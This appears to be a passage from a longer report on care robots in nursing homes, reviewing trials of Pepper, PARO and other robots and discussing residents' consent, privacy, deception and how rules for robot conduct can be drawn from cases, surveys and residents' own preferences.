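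## Robots that have worked in nursing homes

Most robots that have worked with nursing-home residents talk, sing, lead exercises or respond to stroking. They don't wash or dress anyone, so the problems they raise are less obvious than those of a hypothetical robot that dresses residents. Some residents refuse them, some grow attached to them, and some mistake them for living things. Researchers and staff also have to monitor the robot, which usually means watching the resident too.

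### Pepper in residents' own rooms

One of the largest controlled trials took place in 2019 in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested Pepper, a humanoid about four feet tall made by SoftBank Robotics, a partner in the study. Pepper chatted with residents, played music, videos and games, and helped them call or message their relatives. Each resident who received one had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks.

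The researchers randomly assigned residents to three groups. The first had a Pepper robot whose software started with assumptions based on the resident's culture (English, Indian or Japanese) and then learned the resident's own tastes. With an English resident, it might wave and bring up football or the Second World War. The second group had a more limited version, which might greet the same person with a bow and ask about sumo wrestling. The third group had usual care and no robot. *The CARESSES study protocol* had set a target of 45 residents, and 33 completed the trial.

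The main positive result concerned emotional wellbeing, scored from 0 to 100:

| Group | Residents | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper with cultural knowledge | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 | +6.3 |
| Pepper with limited software | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 | +0.7 |
| No robot | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 | −15.2 |

The difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but about 70% of it comes from the fall in the group without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some of these residents may have been disappointed to see others get one. If so, part of Pepper's apparent benefit is harm the trial did to them. The two groups did not differ significantly on eleven other scores, including loneliness. The result is mildly encouraging at best, and two weeks is too short to show what happens once the novelty wears off.

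The team invited 99 residents who seemed suitable, and 45 agreed to take part. Ten of those dropped out before the sessions began, and two more withdrew after one or two sessions with the robot. The most common reason for declining was tiredness, which 14 people gave. Five weren't interested, three were too busy, and three objected to robots in care homes. Some of those who said they were too tired may just have been declining politely, but the researchers were right to accept the answer either way.

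In three cases, the family refused. This is odd, because the trial admitted only residents with fairly good cognition, most of whom could presumably decide for themselves. In England, relatives can't refuse on behalf of an adult who has the capacity to decide. The paper doesn't report whether these three residents wanted a robot.

The trial handled entry to the bedroom fairly well. A familiar staff member introduced each resident to the researcher. Setting up the equipment took about an hour, and the resident could choose whether to be there. Pepper started within three feet of the resident, who could then say how close it should stay. It turned to face the resident but didn't follow them around the room, so it couldn't enter the bathroom while they were using it.

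No one else was in the room during the sessions, but researchers nearby watched and listened throughout, for safety and to fix faults. The residents knew this, and Papadopoulos and colleagues accept that it may have affected what the residents said. Over three hours in her own bedroom, a resident may well want to change her blouse or use a commode, so a trial like this needs an easy way to pause the monitoring.

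The trial provides no evidence on residents refusing medicine, because the researchers left out medication reminders on ethical grounds. It also excluded people with severe dementia and those whom staff thought likely to become aggressive, so it did not cover the residents who would find a robot hardest to understand or refuse.

### Consent, cameras and a borrowed voice

A review by Wong and colleagues summarises a study by some of the CARESSES researchers in which care-home workers worried about residents' privacy, especially because Pepper has cameras in its forehead. A resident could turn the robot to face the wall, but a robot programmed to look at her would turn back. In another study in the review, staff felt that their own work was being monitored by robots.

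In *Humanoide Roboter in der Pflege*, an opinion piece in taz, a neurologist who specialises in old age accepts that the robot Pepper can make life more satisfying for people with mild dementia. But she argues that people whose judgement has changed may not realise that a machine is causing their feelings. Most have lifelong habits for dealing with people and animals, but none for dealing with robots. She asks whether it is right to expose them to an encounter they can't assess.

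Her argument needs some limit, since a radio can also move someone who has lost track of where the voice is coming from. Unlike a radio, Pepper turns towards residents and answers them, which makes it easier to believe that somebody is there. That seems a good reason for staff to stay close during the first few meetings and watch how the resident responds, even if a relative or other proxy has already agreed.

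A robot that spoke in a relative's voice could be a much stronger deception. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, a professional caregiver describes getting a phone call at work while her mother, who has dementia, raged in the background. No one in the family could go to her mother, and the caregiver would have been glad to send a Pepper robot that spoke in her own voice.

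The daughter's wish is understandable, but her mother might think she was really there. The mother might then confide in the robot, or agree to a wash she would have refused from anyone else. If the daughter could spare five minutes, the two could have a real conversation by phone, on loudspeaker. The interviews concern what people would like, so there is no evidence that hearing the robot use her daughter's voice would have calmed the mother.

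One nursing-home resident interviewed for *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper* thought Pepper might give newcomers someone to talk to while they were lonely and still settling in. This modest use doesn't require anyone to mistake the robot for a person.

### A dementia therapy group with hidden operators

A robot in a German care home deceived residents about who was in control. *What helps, what hinders?* (Wasic, Erzgräber and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot project that added the robot to group therapy for six to eight residents with dementia. The sessions lasted about two hours and combined movement, everyday tasks and mental exercises. The robot, a Scitos G5, was about 1.8 metres tall and shaped like a board-game pawn, with movable eyes. Over four periods of use, it greeted residents, read them news and horoscopes, told jokes and led karaoke.

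In the first period, engineers steered the robot from outside the room, but to the residents it seemed to act by itself. Researchers call this the "Wizard of Oz" method, and it lets them try out an idea before they have built the software for it. The CARESSES team avoided this method because they wanted to test a robot that worked autonomously.

The German project also had a focus group, which met four times between September 2017 and June 2019. Its ten to twelve members included a nurse, therapists, managers, engineers, an ethicist and one resident with dementia. They felt that hiding the operators deceived the residents, although they recognised that the method helped the project. They wanted it to be visible that a human was controlling the robot.

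From the second period onwards, the therapists controlled the robot themselves with a tablet in the therapy room. This was more honest, but the tablet distracted them too much from the residents. The focus group then asked for simpler, partly automated controls. These would let the therapists focus more on residents, but residents would again see a robot acting with no obvious operator, so somebody would need to keep explaining how it worked.

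A hidden operator would be far worse in a bedroom, because a resident might undress in front of a robot she thinks is running on its own while an engineer watches through its cameras.

For the therapy group, residents and their legal proxies had to consent to the use of their data. The focus group wanted participation to remain voluntary at all times and asked staff to respect scepticism and refusal. These are good principles, but the published results don't include how often residents refused or what the therapists did when one got up to leave.

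The project also handled recording differently for the focus group and the residents. Some members of the focus group, which included nurses and engineers, would take part only if nobody made audio or video recordings of the meetings, so the researchers took notes by hand. But the researchers filmed the robot at work in the therapy sessions and showed clips to the focus group, with the faces blacked out and only the robot's voice audible to protect the residents' identities. People with dementia are less likely to demand that nobody record them, so somebody should ask on their behalf whether written notes would be enough.

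The focus group was also wary of robots that deal with emotions. At one stage the robot responded to news stories with remarks such as "That sounds sad". The residents didn't react, and the remarks often didn't fit the story. The group had the robot ask "What do you think of that?" instead, and the therapist led the discussion.

The group also rejected three proposed uses because of ethical concerns: helping residents eat, handling aggression and measuring emotions. The curtain rule, by contrast, depends on measuring distress. The group did accept a robot that greeted residents by name after comparing their faces with stored photographs.

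The robot was perhaps most useful when it read to the group, because a therapist could then help one resident use the toilet. This reverses the usual proposal for care robots, in which the machine gives the intimate care and a person entertains the residents.

### Robot pets that residents believe are real

PARO, a robot seal, appears in 11 of the 33 studies that Wong and colleagues reviewed, more than any other robot. It learns from how people respond and repeats actions that led them to stroke it. Staff in different studies feared that it would infantilise residents, because it looks like a toy, or deceive those who took it for a real animal.

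The worries that PARO deceives residents and that it insults them tend to apply to different people. A resident who knows that PARO is a machine isn't deceived, but she may be insulted when a carer puts it in her lap. One who believes it is alive may not feel insulted, although her daughter may feel insulted on her behalf. Staff therefore need to know what each resident believes about the robot to tell which problem they have.

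*The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) analysed interviews from August to November 2021 with 22 care professionals and managers from eight nursing homes in Ireland. Only seven of the 22 had used a robot pet with residents, and the researchers showed everyone a short video of PARO and of a cheaper robotic cat. They didn't interview any residents.

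Staff who had used the robots mostly did not mind if a resident thought the robot cat was real. Some went along with it and asked the resident whether the kitten was all right in its basket. Staff found that the robots calmed people and gave them something to talk about. One resident with very limited speech could answer a question about how the cat felt but might not answer anything else.

One care professional disagreed and thought staff should introduce the cat as a robot. She feared that a resident who believed it was alive would become upset when it never ate or drank. Another interviewee had seen a similar problem with a resident who couldn't walk safely on her own. The resident risked a fall each time she got up to fetch milk for the cat, and she grew irritated when staff stopped her. Staff could have kept her in her chair by bringing a saucer of milk, but that would have deepened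 the deception.

Critics of robot pets argue that making a machine look alive is itself deceitful and fails to respect residents' dignity. Others judge the deception by its motives and consequences. Some people with dementia enjoy caring for a robot they know isn't real. Koh and colleagues think the philosophical debate puts too much weight on deception, since staff cared more about how residents were feeling. But staff see a calm resident and have an easier shift, so their comfort with robot pets doesn't show whether using them is fair to residents.

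Letting a resident believe that a robot cat is real is morally different from using that belief to get her to do something. Correcting her every morning would be unkind and probably useless. Some of the interviewees used robot pets to encourage residents to get out of bed or take their medicine. That may be as innocent as bringing the cat along to cheer a resident up. But if a carer told her that the cat would be sad unless she swallowed her tablet, she would be agreeing because of something the carer knew to be false.

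Residents' attachment to the robots also caused practical problems. One resident became so possessive of her robot that she wouldn't let anyone else hold it, and the staff tried to get more robots. In some homes, staff gradually withdrew a robot because a resident's attachment to it was disrupting her daily routine. A nurse in one of the studies that Wong and colleagues reviewed recalled two residents fighting over a single PARO.

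Giving each resident her own robot would reduce the quarrels and the risk of spreading infection. But PARO costs about €6,000, while the robotic cat costs €110 to €130. Only two of the Irish interviewees mentioned privacy, and both soon dismissed the concern because they believed the robots stored no personal information. A home can't assume the same of newer companion robots with cameras.

### Extra work in a Japanese home

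In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes what he saw when a nursing home in Kanagawa Prefecture, near Tokyo, tried PARO, Pepper and a lifting robot called Hug. Staff had to watch one resident who became so attached to PARO that she refused to eat or go to bed without it, and another who kept trying to pull off its fur.

Care workers stopped using Hug, a lifting robot, within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long and it could lift only a few residents comfortably. Pepper led exercise sessions, but residents joined in only if a care worker stood beside it, copied its movements and repeated what it said. The robots therefore took up time that staff might have spent with residents, although their promoters had promised to free up that time.

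This was one home, and an improved lifting machine might do better. But the complaint is common. Staff in the studies that Wong and colleagues reviewed also described having to clean and charge robots, having to carry PARO from resident to resident, and finding a delivery robot too big for the corridors. A manager who expects a robot to free staff for conversation should check after a month whether it has.

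### At the bedroom door in a Danish care centre

The SMOOTH project planned a robot for the Ølby care centre in Køge, Denmark, and had to decide whether it should enter residents' rooms. *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On*, by Fischer, Seibt and colleagues, describes the design stage, so it provides evidence about plans, not results. The team considered using the robot to collect laundry and rubbish, bring residents water to prevent dehydration, and guide them around the building. They then spent 24 hours observing two departments, held focus groups, and worked through prototypes with residents and staff.

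Serving water was the wrong task for the robot, because none of the residents drank water and few could have managed a plain glass. Staff looked after only five or six residents in each unit and already knew what each one liked to drink, and from which cup. The team changed the task to serving coffee between meals, which they hoped would encourage residents to stay in the common room instead of going back to their own rooms. That may help a lonely resident, but one who goes back to her room after breakfast may want to be alone, and the robot should either offer her coffee there or not disturb her.

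The team considered whether the laundry robot should enter residents' rooms or wait in the corridor. If it entered, its cameras and microphones would record video and sound in the rooms, and it might also carry germs from one room to the next. If it waited in the corridor, it would not record inside the rooms, but care workers would still have to carry the heavy bags to the door. The team left both options open, with the choice depending partly on hygiene and on whether the resident agreed to let the robot in.

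Whether the robot enters the room matters more for guiding. If it came in before lunch, it could chat with a resident while she got ready. This would save the care worker time, but the robot's cameras might be running while the resident changed her clothes. The team planned to build versions that do and don't enter the room, and let the caregiver or the institution choose. The resident should choose, as in the plan for laundry, because it is her room and she is the one getting ready.

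Cost also affected how polite the robot would seem. An early design carried the drinks in front, so the robot would face the person it was serving. A later design moved them to the back, because a front tray would have blocked a laser scanner and required a second one at about €5,000. The robot would therefore turn its back on each resident to offer a cup, which would seem rude in a waiter. The team discovered this problem only by asking what kind of encounter they were designing.

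### Newer deployments

Barcelona has sent 600 robots to private homes and care centres, according to NDTV's *Dancing Robots Bring Support, Company To Barcelona Elderly*. The city calls this a pilot project for people in the early stages of cognitive decline. The robots give reminders about medicine and appointments, and users can call a social worker through them. In an emergency, someone can switch on the camera remotely to see what has happened. A councillor said the city wants the robots to be able, in future, to detect when someone has fallen and can't respond.

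The woman in the article lives at home with two cats and likes knowing that people behind the robot are looking out for her. Residents in the German therapy group didn't know about the people behind the robot during the first period. In a care centre, staff could usually walk down the corridor and look instead of switching on the camera.

In Australia, care homes are trying out Abi, a colourful companion robot from Andromeda Robotics. Drawing on reporting by The Guardian, Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial y robots en residencias desafían la relación tradicional* (2026) repeats the company's claims, which are not trial results, that Abi recognises faces, understands emotions, remembers conversations and speaks 90 languages. The home should know who can retrieve any conversations Abi stores, because a resident may tell a friendly robot about her money or her son's divorce and then forget that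 she did.

Wendy Moyle, who runs a social robotics laboratory at Griffith University in Queensland, welcomes robots for lonely residents but wants Australia to think beyond entertainment. She points out that many people move into care because they are incontinent or can no longer shower or dress alone. She would rather have technology that helps people stay at home or frees staff to spend time with residents. Companion robots like Abi are arriving well before machines that could help with showering, dressing or incontinence.

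The vice president of the Shenzhen Nursing Home in China told Global Times that the home has used robots since 2019 and that they play a growing part in companionship and "psychological counseling". One small robot listens to a resident's stories, sums up her feelings and comforts her. The German focus group wanted to leave this kind of work to people. In the same article, the manufacturer UBTECH claims that its model for companion robots recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. The article gives no details of who tested the model or on whom, so a home cannot tell from this figure how well the robot would recognise emotions in a resident with dementia.

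The clearest recent example in North America is the Stretch robot, though it is being piloted in a New Hampshire couple's apartment rather than a care home. The university laboratory running the pilot also asked focus groups of older adults in memory-care units what kind of robot they would like. Many preferred robots that looked like pets, and a common comment was that Stretch looked like a coat hanger, the Los Angeles Times reports. The professor in charge has since concluded that looks don't matter. That may be true for a couple who need reminders about lunch, but the robot's looks might matter to a resident who wakes to find it moving towards her bed.

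Evidence from North American nursing homes is mostly older and concerns social robots. One of these robots, Tangy, calls bingo numbers, and staff told researchers that some residents couldn't follow it because it didn't speak their language.

In the Netherlands, the researcher Bob Hofstede watched older people use social robots at home and in residential care. ICT&health (2026) reports that a talking robot that worked well at home was often drowned out by background noise in a busy care setting, while a cuddly robot held people's attention more easily. If a television is loud enough to drown out a robot, the robot probably can't hear a resident quietly say no either.

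### No robot in charge of the curtains

No robot in these trials or deployments decides whether to open a resident's curtains, dress her against her wishes or override her refusal of medicine. The nearest case is the wheeled humanoid in Shenzhen, which reportedly folds clothes and tidies residents' rooms, but the account doesn't include any decision about a resident's body or privacy. Some home may have tried such a thing without publishing it, since motorised curtains with voice control are ordinary household goods that few people would write a paper about.

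The gap is partly deliberate. The CARESSES team left out medicine reminders, the German focus group rejected help with eating, and the Danish team considered keeping its robot out of bedrooms. In *Use of a Humanoid Robot in Supporting Dementia Care*, participants wanted a care partner to stay in control of Pepper. *Service Robots in Nursing Homes (SeRoNu)* treats questions about who is responsible in dangerous situations as less urgent, because Pepper did no fully autonomous or life-critical tasks. Researchers have so far avoided the decisions that the curtain rule is about, so the lack of reported disasters is not evidence that a robot would make them well.

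Over half of the residents invited to try Pepper declined, so designers should expect many residents not to want the robot in their room. Residents also become attached to robots, which can change what their agreement means. A woman who loves her robot may let it open the curtains because she doesn't want to upset it, and a rule that requires only a spoken "yes" wouldn't account for this.

These studies don't show how an undressed resident would feel if a machine refused her, or how often it would wrongly judge her to be undressed. They also provide little evidence about residents with severe dementia, whom the strongest trial excluded. The Irish study relied only on staff for information about residents.

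Researchers could learn something about the curtain rule without asking anyone to undress. Residents who are dressed and have agreed to take part could ask a robot to open their curtains. On different days, the robot could obey at once, check with them first, or refuse and give a reason. Somebody could then ask the residents how each response felt. They would need to know beforehand that the robot might refuse, and a person should be there to open the curtains if it did.

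## Drawing rules from cases

Without trials of such decisions, designers have to draw most of their rules from cases, either imagined or taken from ordinary care. A case makes them say what should happen to a particular person in a particular room. It can expose several things that a principle such as "respect privacy" hides:

- a hidden value, as when a competent woman who wants the morning light shows that privacy can mean control over who sees her
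- a missing exception, such as one for the unconscious resident who cannot assent to a call for help
- a missing capability, since that exception is useless until the robot can tell whether she responds
- a person nobody asked, such as the half-dressed roommate, whom the original curtain rule ignores

A case doesn't settle what the robot should do. Somebody has to judge it, and the methods differ mainly in whom they ask.

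| Who judges | What they do with the case | What the designer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | say what a good carer would do | a general principle |
| A mixed group | discuss it until nobody raises a new concern | a rule with exceptions |
| The public | mark which actions are acceptable | limits that most people support |
| The user | chooses between options | a profile of her own values |
| Care staff and engineers | compare what they mean, then watch the robot | technical limits |

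The Andersons relied on ethicists, and Townsend and colleagues' five-stage process relies on a mixed group. The other three approaches rely more on the judgement of the people affected, though not always the residents.

### What 223 strangers would allow

One group of researchers took the role of developers and used an online survey to look for rules that nearly everyone would accept. Their hypothetical robot looks after Annie, who refuses a medicine. Without it, she will develop an episode of one of eight non-fatal conditions. The researchers graded the conditions by "disability weight", a scale on which 0 is full health and 1 is as bad as death. The weights ran from 0.003 for mild vision impairment to 0.778 for acute schizophrenia.

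For each condition, respondents chose which of 12 actions the robot was allowed to take. Six concerned privacy and ranged from doing nothing to texting people on a list that Annie can't change. In the other six, which concerned autonomy, the robot could accept her decision, repeat the request, refuse her other orders, cut off her television and internet, block the doorway, or hold her down and give the medicine by force.

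The researchers kept 223 of the 304 completed surveys. They dropped people who failed a control question or whose IP address was a duplicate or outside the United States. The median age was 34 and the oldest respondent was 67. Few worked in health care.

Respondents also ranked the actions by how intrusive they were. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), their agreement was 0.64 for autonomy but only 0.37 for privacy. They agreed more about particular cases. For about half of the 96 combinations of actions and conditions, more than 75% of respondents gave the same answer.

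Severity mattered more for privacy than for autonomy. In the survey's regression, the average share of people who would allow a privacy action rises from about 45% for the mildest condition to 67% for the most severe, compared with a rise from 32% to 43% for autonomy actions. The difference between the slopes just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

The researchers drew five rules from the answers:

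1. Always repeat the request to take the medicine.
2. Never restrain the patient.
3. Always take some action if the patient has acute schizophrenia.
4. If the condition is severe, record the refusal and tell the doctor, a trusted person or both.
5. Never restrict the patient's autonomy over a less severe condition.

The second rule has the best support, because people agreed on it for every condition and it protects the patient. The first rule goes further than the answers, because respondents said that the robot *may* ask again, not that it always should. It also sets no limit on how often the robot asks. Respondents didn't regard repeating the request as a violation of autonomy, whereas the Andersons' ethicist scored a second attempt as a loss.

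The link with severity is also hard to interpret. The three most severe conditions were Parkinson's disease, depression and schizophrenia, and the survey text gave no information about whether Annie had the capacity to decide. Some respondents may have allowed more because they doubted her judgement rather than because the harm was greater. A designer who concluded that a robot may press harder as the danger grows could apply that rule to a clear-headed woman refusing insulin.

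Agreement above 75% can still leave nearly a quarter of people objecting, and even near-unanimous agreement among healthy 34-year-olds wouldn't give anyone authority over Annie. A survey like this is better for finding things a robot must never do than for justifying intrusions on people who weren't asked. The researchers suspect that respondents imagined the missing details differently and expect more agreement about a real robot in a known setting. A care home could test this with its own residents and staff, although that would take longer than the online survey, which typically takes less than a day and costs under a dollar a response.

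### A robot that learns its user's values

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn wants a care robot to follow the values of the person it looks after. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (2019), she makes three objections to the Andersons' method. The method relies on ethicists, although reasonable people disagree about ethics and it is unclear what would make someone an expert. Its duties are too coarse to separate, for example, physical health from mental wellbeing. The learned principle applies to everyone in the same way, whatever they value.

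Her alternative has four steps:

1. Researchers interview the people concerned about which values matter in care, using Nussbaum's list of capabilities as a framework. They discuss the answers in focus groups to catch "adaptive preferences", which are wishes that people have lowered to fit bad circumstances. An older woman may ask for little because she believes she deserves little.
2. They write scenarios in which these values conflict. How often should the robot check on someone who isn't moving? Should it send her medical readings to a hospital?
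3. Programmers turn the scenarios into algorithms.
4. Each new user chooses between options in the scenarios, and the robot builds a profile of her values. If she ranks autonomy highly and doesn't worry much about accidents, it checks on her less obtrusively. It keeps adjusting the profile as she reacts to its decisions.

Misselhorn, in *Machine Ethics in Care*, calls such a robot a "moral avatar", an extension of its user's moral character. She contrasts it with the Utilibot, a proposed robot that would use pulse, blood pressure and other readings to choose the action that would most benefit its user's health. The Utilibot could learn from these readings what raises a woman's blood pressure, but not whether she would rather be left alone.

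Misselhorn considers several objections. A follower of Kant might say that people give up part of their autonomy and dignity when they hand moral decisions to a machine. She replies that the avatar decides only where its users can't, that they exercise their moral judgement in setting it up, and that they can overrule it at any time. Others might prefer a machine that users operate remotely, but it couldn't remind them about tablets they had forgotten. Some care ethicists think that prizing autonomy misunderstands how dependent people in care are. Misselhorn finds this patronising towards those who want to run their own lives, and she seems right.

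Her reliance on users overruling the robot is less convincing, because it helps only if the user notices in time. A resident can't take back a message that the robot has already sent to her daughter. The robot should get the user's agreement before doing anything that can't be undone.

A ranking of values can also mislead. A resident may be happy for the robot to send her pulse to the hospital but not want anyone told about a missed tablet. She puts health above privacy in the first case and privacy above health in the second. Software that uses one ranking for both will get at least one wrong, so it should keep a separate answer for each task.

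Misselhorn designed the avatar for physically frail people who live at home and have no cognitive impairment, and she says it is not meant for care residences. She also leaves out relatives and carers, because her users can decide for themselves. A care home could borrow the idea of asking each person, but it would need another way to ask many of its residents.

### What nurses and engineers mean by the same word

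After people have named their values, engineers still have to turn them into a design. Landuyt (2026) studied this step for a Delft master's thesis, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, during an internship at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a Dutch robotics company. The team was working on how a TIAGo robot moves among people. One engineer wanted to consider patients' experience but said, "Because you cannot measure it, it is difficult to take into account".

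Landuyt used care-centred value-sensitive design. Value-sensitive design is a method for building human values into a technology from the start. The care-centred version, developed by the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe, takes its values from care ethics and compares care before and after the robot arrives. Landuyt found that engineers and care staff used the same words for different things:

| Word | Care staff | Engineers |
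|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | reading a person's body and unspoken signals | a sensor detecting something |
| Responsibility | relieving staff of work | who is liable if the robot fails |
| Competence | people trust the robot and go along with it | the robot completes its task |
| Responsiveness | the patient feels heard | a light or click confirms a command |
| Reciprocity | contact, such as care with a coffee | pleasant but optional |
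| Justice | not excluding older people who find machines hard | a standard solution for everyone |

The thesis's abstract reports 19 interviewees, but its methods chapter describes formal interviews with only four engineers. Landuyt learned what care staff thought by observing project partners' interviews and asking questions while the robot was on site. The table is therefore evidence about one project, as Landuyt also says, and not about the two professions in general.

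Landuyt connected the two vocabularies by breaking care down into values, then norms, then technical requirements. Responsiveness became the norm that people should be able to understand the robot's movements, which required a planner that shows where the robot is heading. Attentiveness became the norm of giving people priority over objects. Justice became the norm of sharing burdens fairly, which required settings that staff could adapt to each place.

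These requirements led to limits on the machine. TIAGo can slide sideways without turning, which is efficient but gives people no clue about where it is going. Landuyt made it turn first and capped its speed at 0.4 metres per second. The controller considers 250 possible paths every twentieth of a second and gives each one a cost:

cost = (goal weight × goal term) + (safety weight × obstacle term) + (social weight × passing term)

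The passing term rewards the robot for keeping to one side of a person instead of wavering between sides. In the code that Landuyt inherited, this reward had a weight of 11 and progress towards the goal had a weight of 2. Both weights could be changed only by editing the program. Landuyt concludes that politeness counted 5.5 times as much as efficiency, but that is true only if the two terms are usually of similar size, which can't be determined from the weights alone. Whatever the true ratio, the programmer who set the weights made an ethical choice that no nurse would have seen.

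Much of what the care staff meant was lost in translating it for the robot. By attentiveness they had meant noticing what a person needs, but the robot's navigation relies on a laser that scans a flat slice of the room about 20 centimetres above the floor. The robot could avoid a resident's legs without detecting that she was crying.

Landuyt then had 20 people, including care receivers, carers and managers, compare the new navigation with the standard kind. Those from hospitals overwhelmingly chose the standard version, which was jerkier but more predictable. Those from care homes favoured the new version, which moved more smoothly and gave way. The sample is small, but the difference is a good reason for a care home to test again how a robot moves around people, even if a hospital has already approved it.

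### Writing the rules, with and without a language model

People who agree on what they want can still struggle to write it as a formal rule. In the *LEGOS-SLEEC* experiment, the eight experts forgot to define events, misspelled names and used the wrong types of data. The software didn't check for these mistakes, so the experts often had to guess what was wrong. When the rules allow something undesirable, the newer version lists the rules that mention the same events instead of sensor values. This was useful when it listed three rules, but with nine it was little better than reading the whole set.

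Experts also leave out what seems too obvious to write, for example that curtains can't open and close at once. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a robot with a low battery must mute its notifications under one rule and send the user a warning under another. The checking software misses this conflict too, because nobody has linked the two actions.

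RAINCOAT, a method developed by Feng and colleagues, uses a large language model to suggest the missing links. The model may propose that two events contradict each other, that one includes the other, or that a condition makes an action impossible. For example, GPT-4 correctly identified that muting contradicts warning. A logical filter then repairs suggestions that conflict with one another, and stakeholders check the rest. Feng and colleagues report that the method was effective and usable in an evaluation with five non-technical stakeholders.

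The filter can't catch an assumption that is false but consistent. For example, a model might suggest that someone who says nothing has not objected. This is consistent with the other rules, but it would be dangerous for a resident who can no longer speak. People also make mistakes when they state such links. The paper's printed definition of "happens before" reverses the order, so its example would require a door to be locked before anyone closed it. Care staff should therefore see each link written as an ordinary sentence about a resident.

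Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, present SLEEC-LLM. When the checker finds a fault, the tool uses a language model to explain the technical counterexample in ordinary language. They say this makes writing and checking rules more efficient. The explanation should help a nurse see why two rules clash, provided that somebody checks it against the counterexample, since it can be fluent but wrong.

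Calinescu and colleagues list the tool as helping to resolve faults as well as understand them, but resolving them needs more care. For example, shortening ALMI's ban on calling for help looked like a technical repair, but it changed how long a resident's refusal counts. If a model proposes such a repair, the people who wrote the rules should ask who would be worse off before accepting it.

### How residents with dementia can take part

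Most of these methods require participants to follow a question about an imagined situation. The survey excluded anyone who failed a control question, and Misselhorn's users have to work through scenarios. Other projects have been slightly more inclusive. Potential users at an Alzheimer's centre helped define ALMI's tasks, and the German therapy project included one resident with dementia in a focus group of ten to twelve. A single resident among so many professionals may find it hard to disagree, even without dementia.

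A resident may be unable to say whether she would mind a robot opening her curtains while she is undressed, but she may still show what she wants when a carer reaches for the curtain. Staff can learn a lot this way before any robot arrives. When she is most alert, a carer could hold up a robe, point to the window and wait. If she takes the robe first on four mornings out of five, the designers can treat that as her preference. The carer should still follow her choice on the morning when it differs.

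This method is limited because the resident may be responding to the carer's tone or to a draught, and because her reaction to a familiar carer doesn't predict her reaction to a machine. Staff should therefore repeat the exercise with different carers, and later with the robot standing still in the room. They should write down what she did ("pushed the robe away twice") separately from what they think it meant.

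Some residents agree to whatever is proposed. A woman who answers every question with "whatever's easiest for you, dear" may have the kind of adaptive preference that worries Misselhorn. Offering her two real options is better than asking if she minds, because neither choice sounds like a complaint.

Testing the rules may count as research. In England and Wales, researchers who want to include a resident who lacks the capacity to consent must, among other safeguards, consult someone who can advise on her wishes. They must also stop if she appears to object, unless they are protecting her from harm or discomfort. Her dissent isn't always binding in everyday care, so she may have more power to refuse a robot during a trial than after the home has bought it. A home could remove that difference by continuing to apply the research standard to everything non-urgent the robot does.

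### When relatives or staff may speak for her

Relatives often know best how a resident used to live. A daughter may know that her mother always slept with the curtains open, or would have been mortified to be seen in a nightdress. But in England and Wales, she can make a care decision for her mother only if she has legal authority, such as a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, and her mother can't make that decision herself. Otherwise, whoever is responsible for the decision should consult her where practicable and consider what she says.

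Staff know how the resident behaves now, which may have changed since she lived at home. They also have interests of their own, some of them legitimate. A carer who needs light to lift someone safely has a good reason to want the curtains open, but should describe this as a staff need, not as the resident's wish. If the designers record both staff needs and residents' wishes as "preferences", they can't see when they conflict.

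The designers could ask a resident's relatives what she used to do, staff what she does now, and whoever has authority what is in her best interests. None of their answers should override what she is refusing at that moment if it can wait. If her daughter says her mother loves the robot, but her mother turns her face to the wall when it comes in, the robot should leave.

A profile like Misselhorn's could help here if a resident made it while she still had capacity. It would then record her past wishes, often in more detail than relatives could give. But she would have made it for a life she could only partly imagine. A woman who once ranked privacy above everything may now be frightened when the door is closed, and the robot should not hold her to the profile.

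### One rule for the home or one for each resident

Misselhorn notes that a robot serving many people would have to weigh their interests against one another, which might be a reason to give each person her own robot. But individual robots are expensive and don't help two roommates who share a window, so it matters more that each resident has her own settings.

One rule can serve a whole home, with the robot acting differently from room to room, if it includes residents' settings as conditions. For example, the robot could open the curtains on request unless the resident is undressed and has asked to be warned, in which case it tells her she is undressed and asks once whether she still wants them open.

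Feng and colleagues give a rule of this kind for DAISY, a robot for assessing emergency patients. The robot must not examine patients of a certain religion unless they direct otherwise or there is a medical emergency. Letting patients direct otherwise is sensible, but the rule starts by assuming what everyone of that religion wants. In a care home, where staff have months to get to know people, the robot should start from what each resident has said or shown.

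The home should fix certain protections for every resident, such as the bans on restraint and on giving medicine after a refusal, so that a busy carer or an anxious son can't switch them off. Residents should control matters of taste and habit, such as curtains, forms of address, reminders and whether the robot may come in. Monitoring is harder to classify, because a resident may want less of it than the home considers safe. She should be able to reduce it as long as she understands the risk. If she doesn't, the home needs a best-interests decision specific to her.

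Personal settings make the rules harder to check. Ten yes-or-no settings allow 1,024 profiles, and two roommates can combine them in over a million ways. Nobody could read through them all, but the checking software can treat each setting as a condition and search for a combination that causes a conflict. The robot must also recognise whose settings apply. If it can't tell which roommate spoke, it should follow the more protective setting and ask.

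### Changing the rules after the robot arrives

Designers can't know every resident's preferences in advance, and residents change. Calinescu and colleagues, like De Sanctis and colleagues, keep the rules separate from the robot's main software so that people can revise them. But they say the harder problem of letting robots adapt to new norms as they encounter them is unsolved, because any guarantee from the original checks applies only to the rules that were checked. Changing a setting may be safe if the software has already searched every value the setting can take, but adding an exception requires somebody to run the checks again.

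A robot that learns from residents' reactions can misinterpret them. Suppose a resident protests each time the robot comes in while she is dressing, but it keeps coming in. After a fortnight, she gives up and stops protesting. Misselhorn's robot, which refines its profile from the user's responses, could treat her silence as approval.

The robot could therefore become more cautious on its own, for example by starting to knock and wait after a resident objects once, but it should become less cautious only when she asks or when somebody entitled to decide for her has reviewed the change. Staff should see both kinds of change, because even extra caution can go wrong. A robot that stops offering her a drink after one refusal may leave her thirsty.

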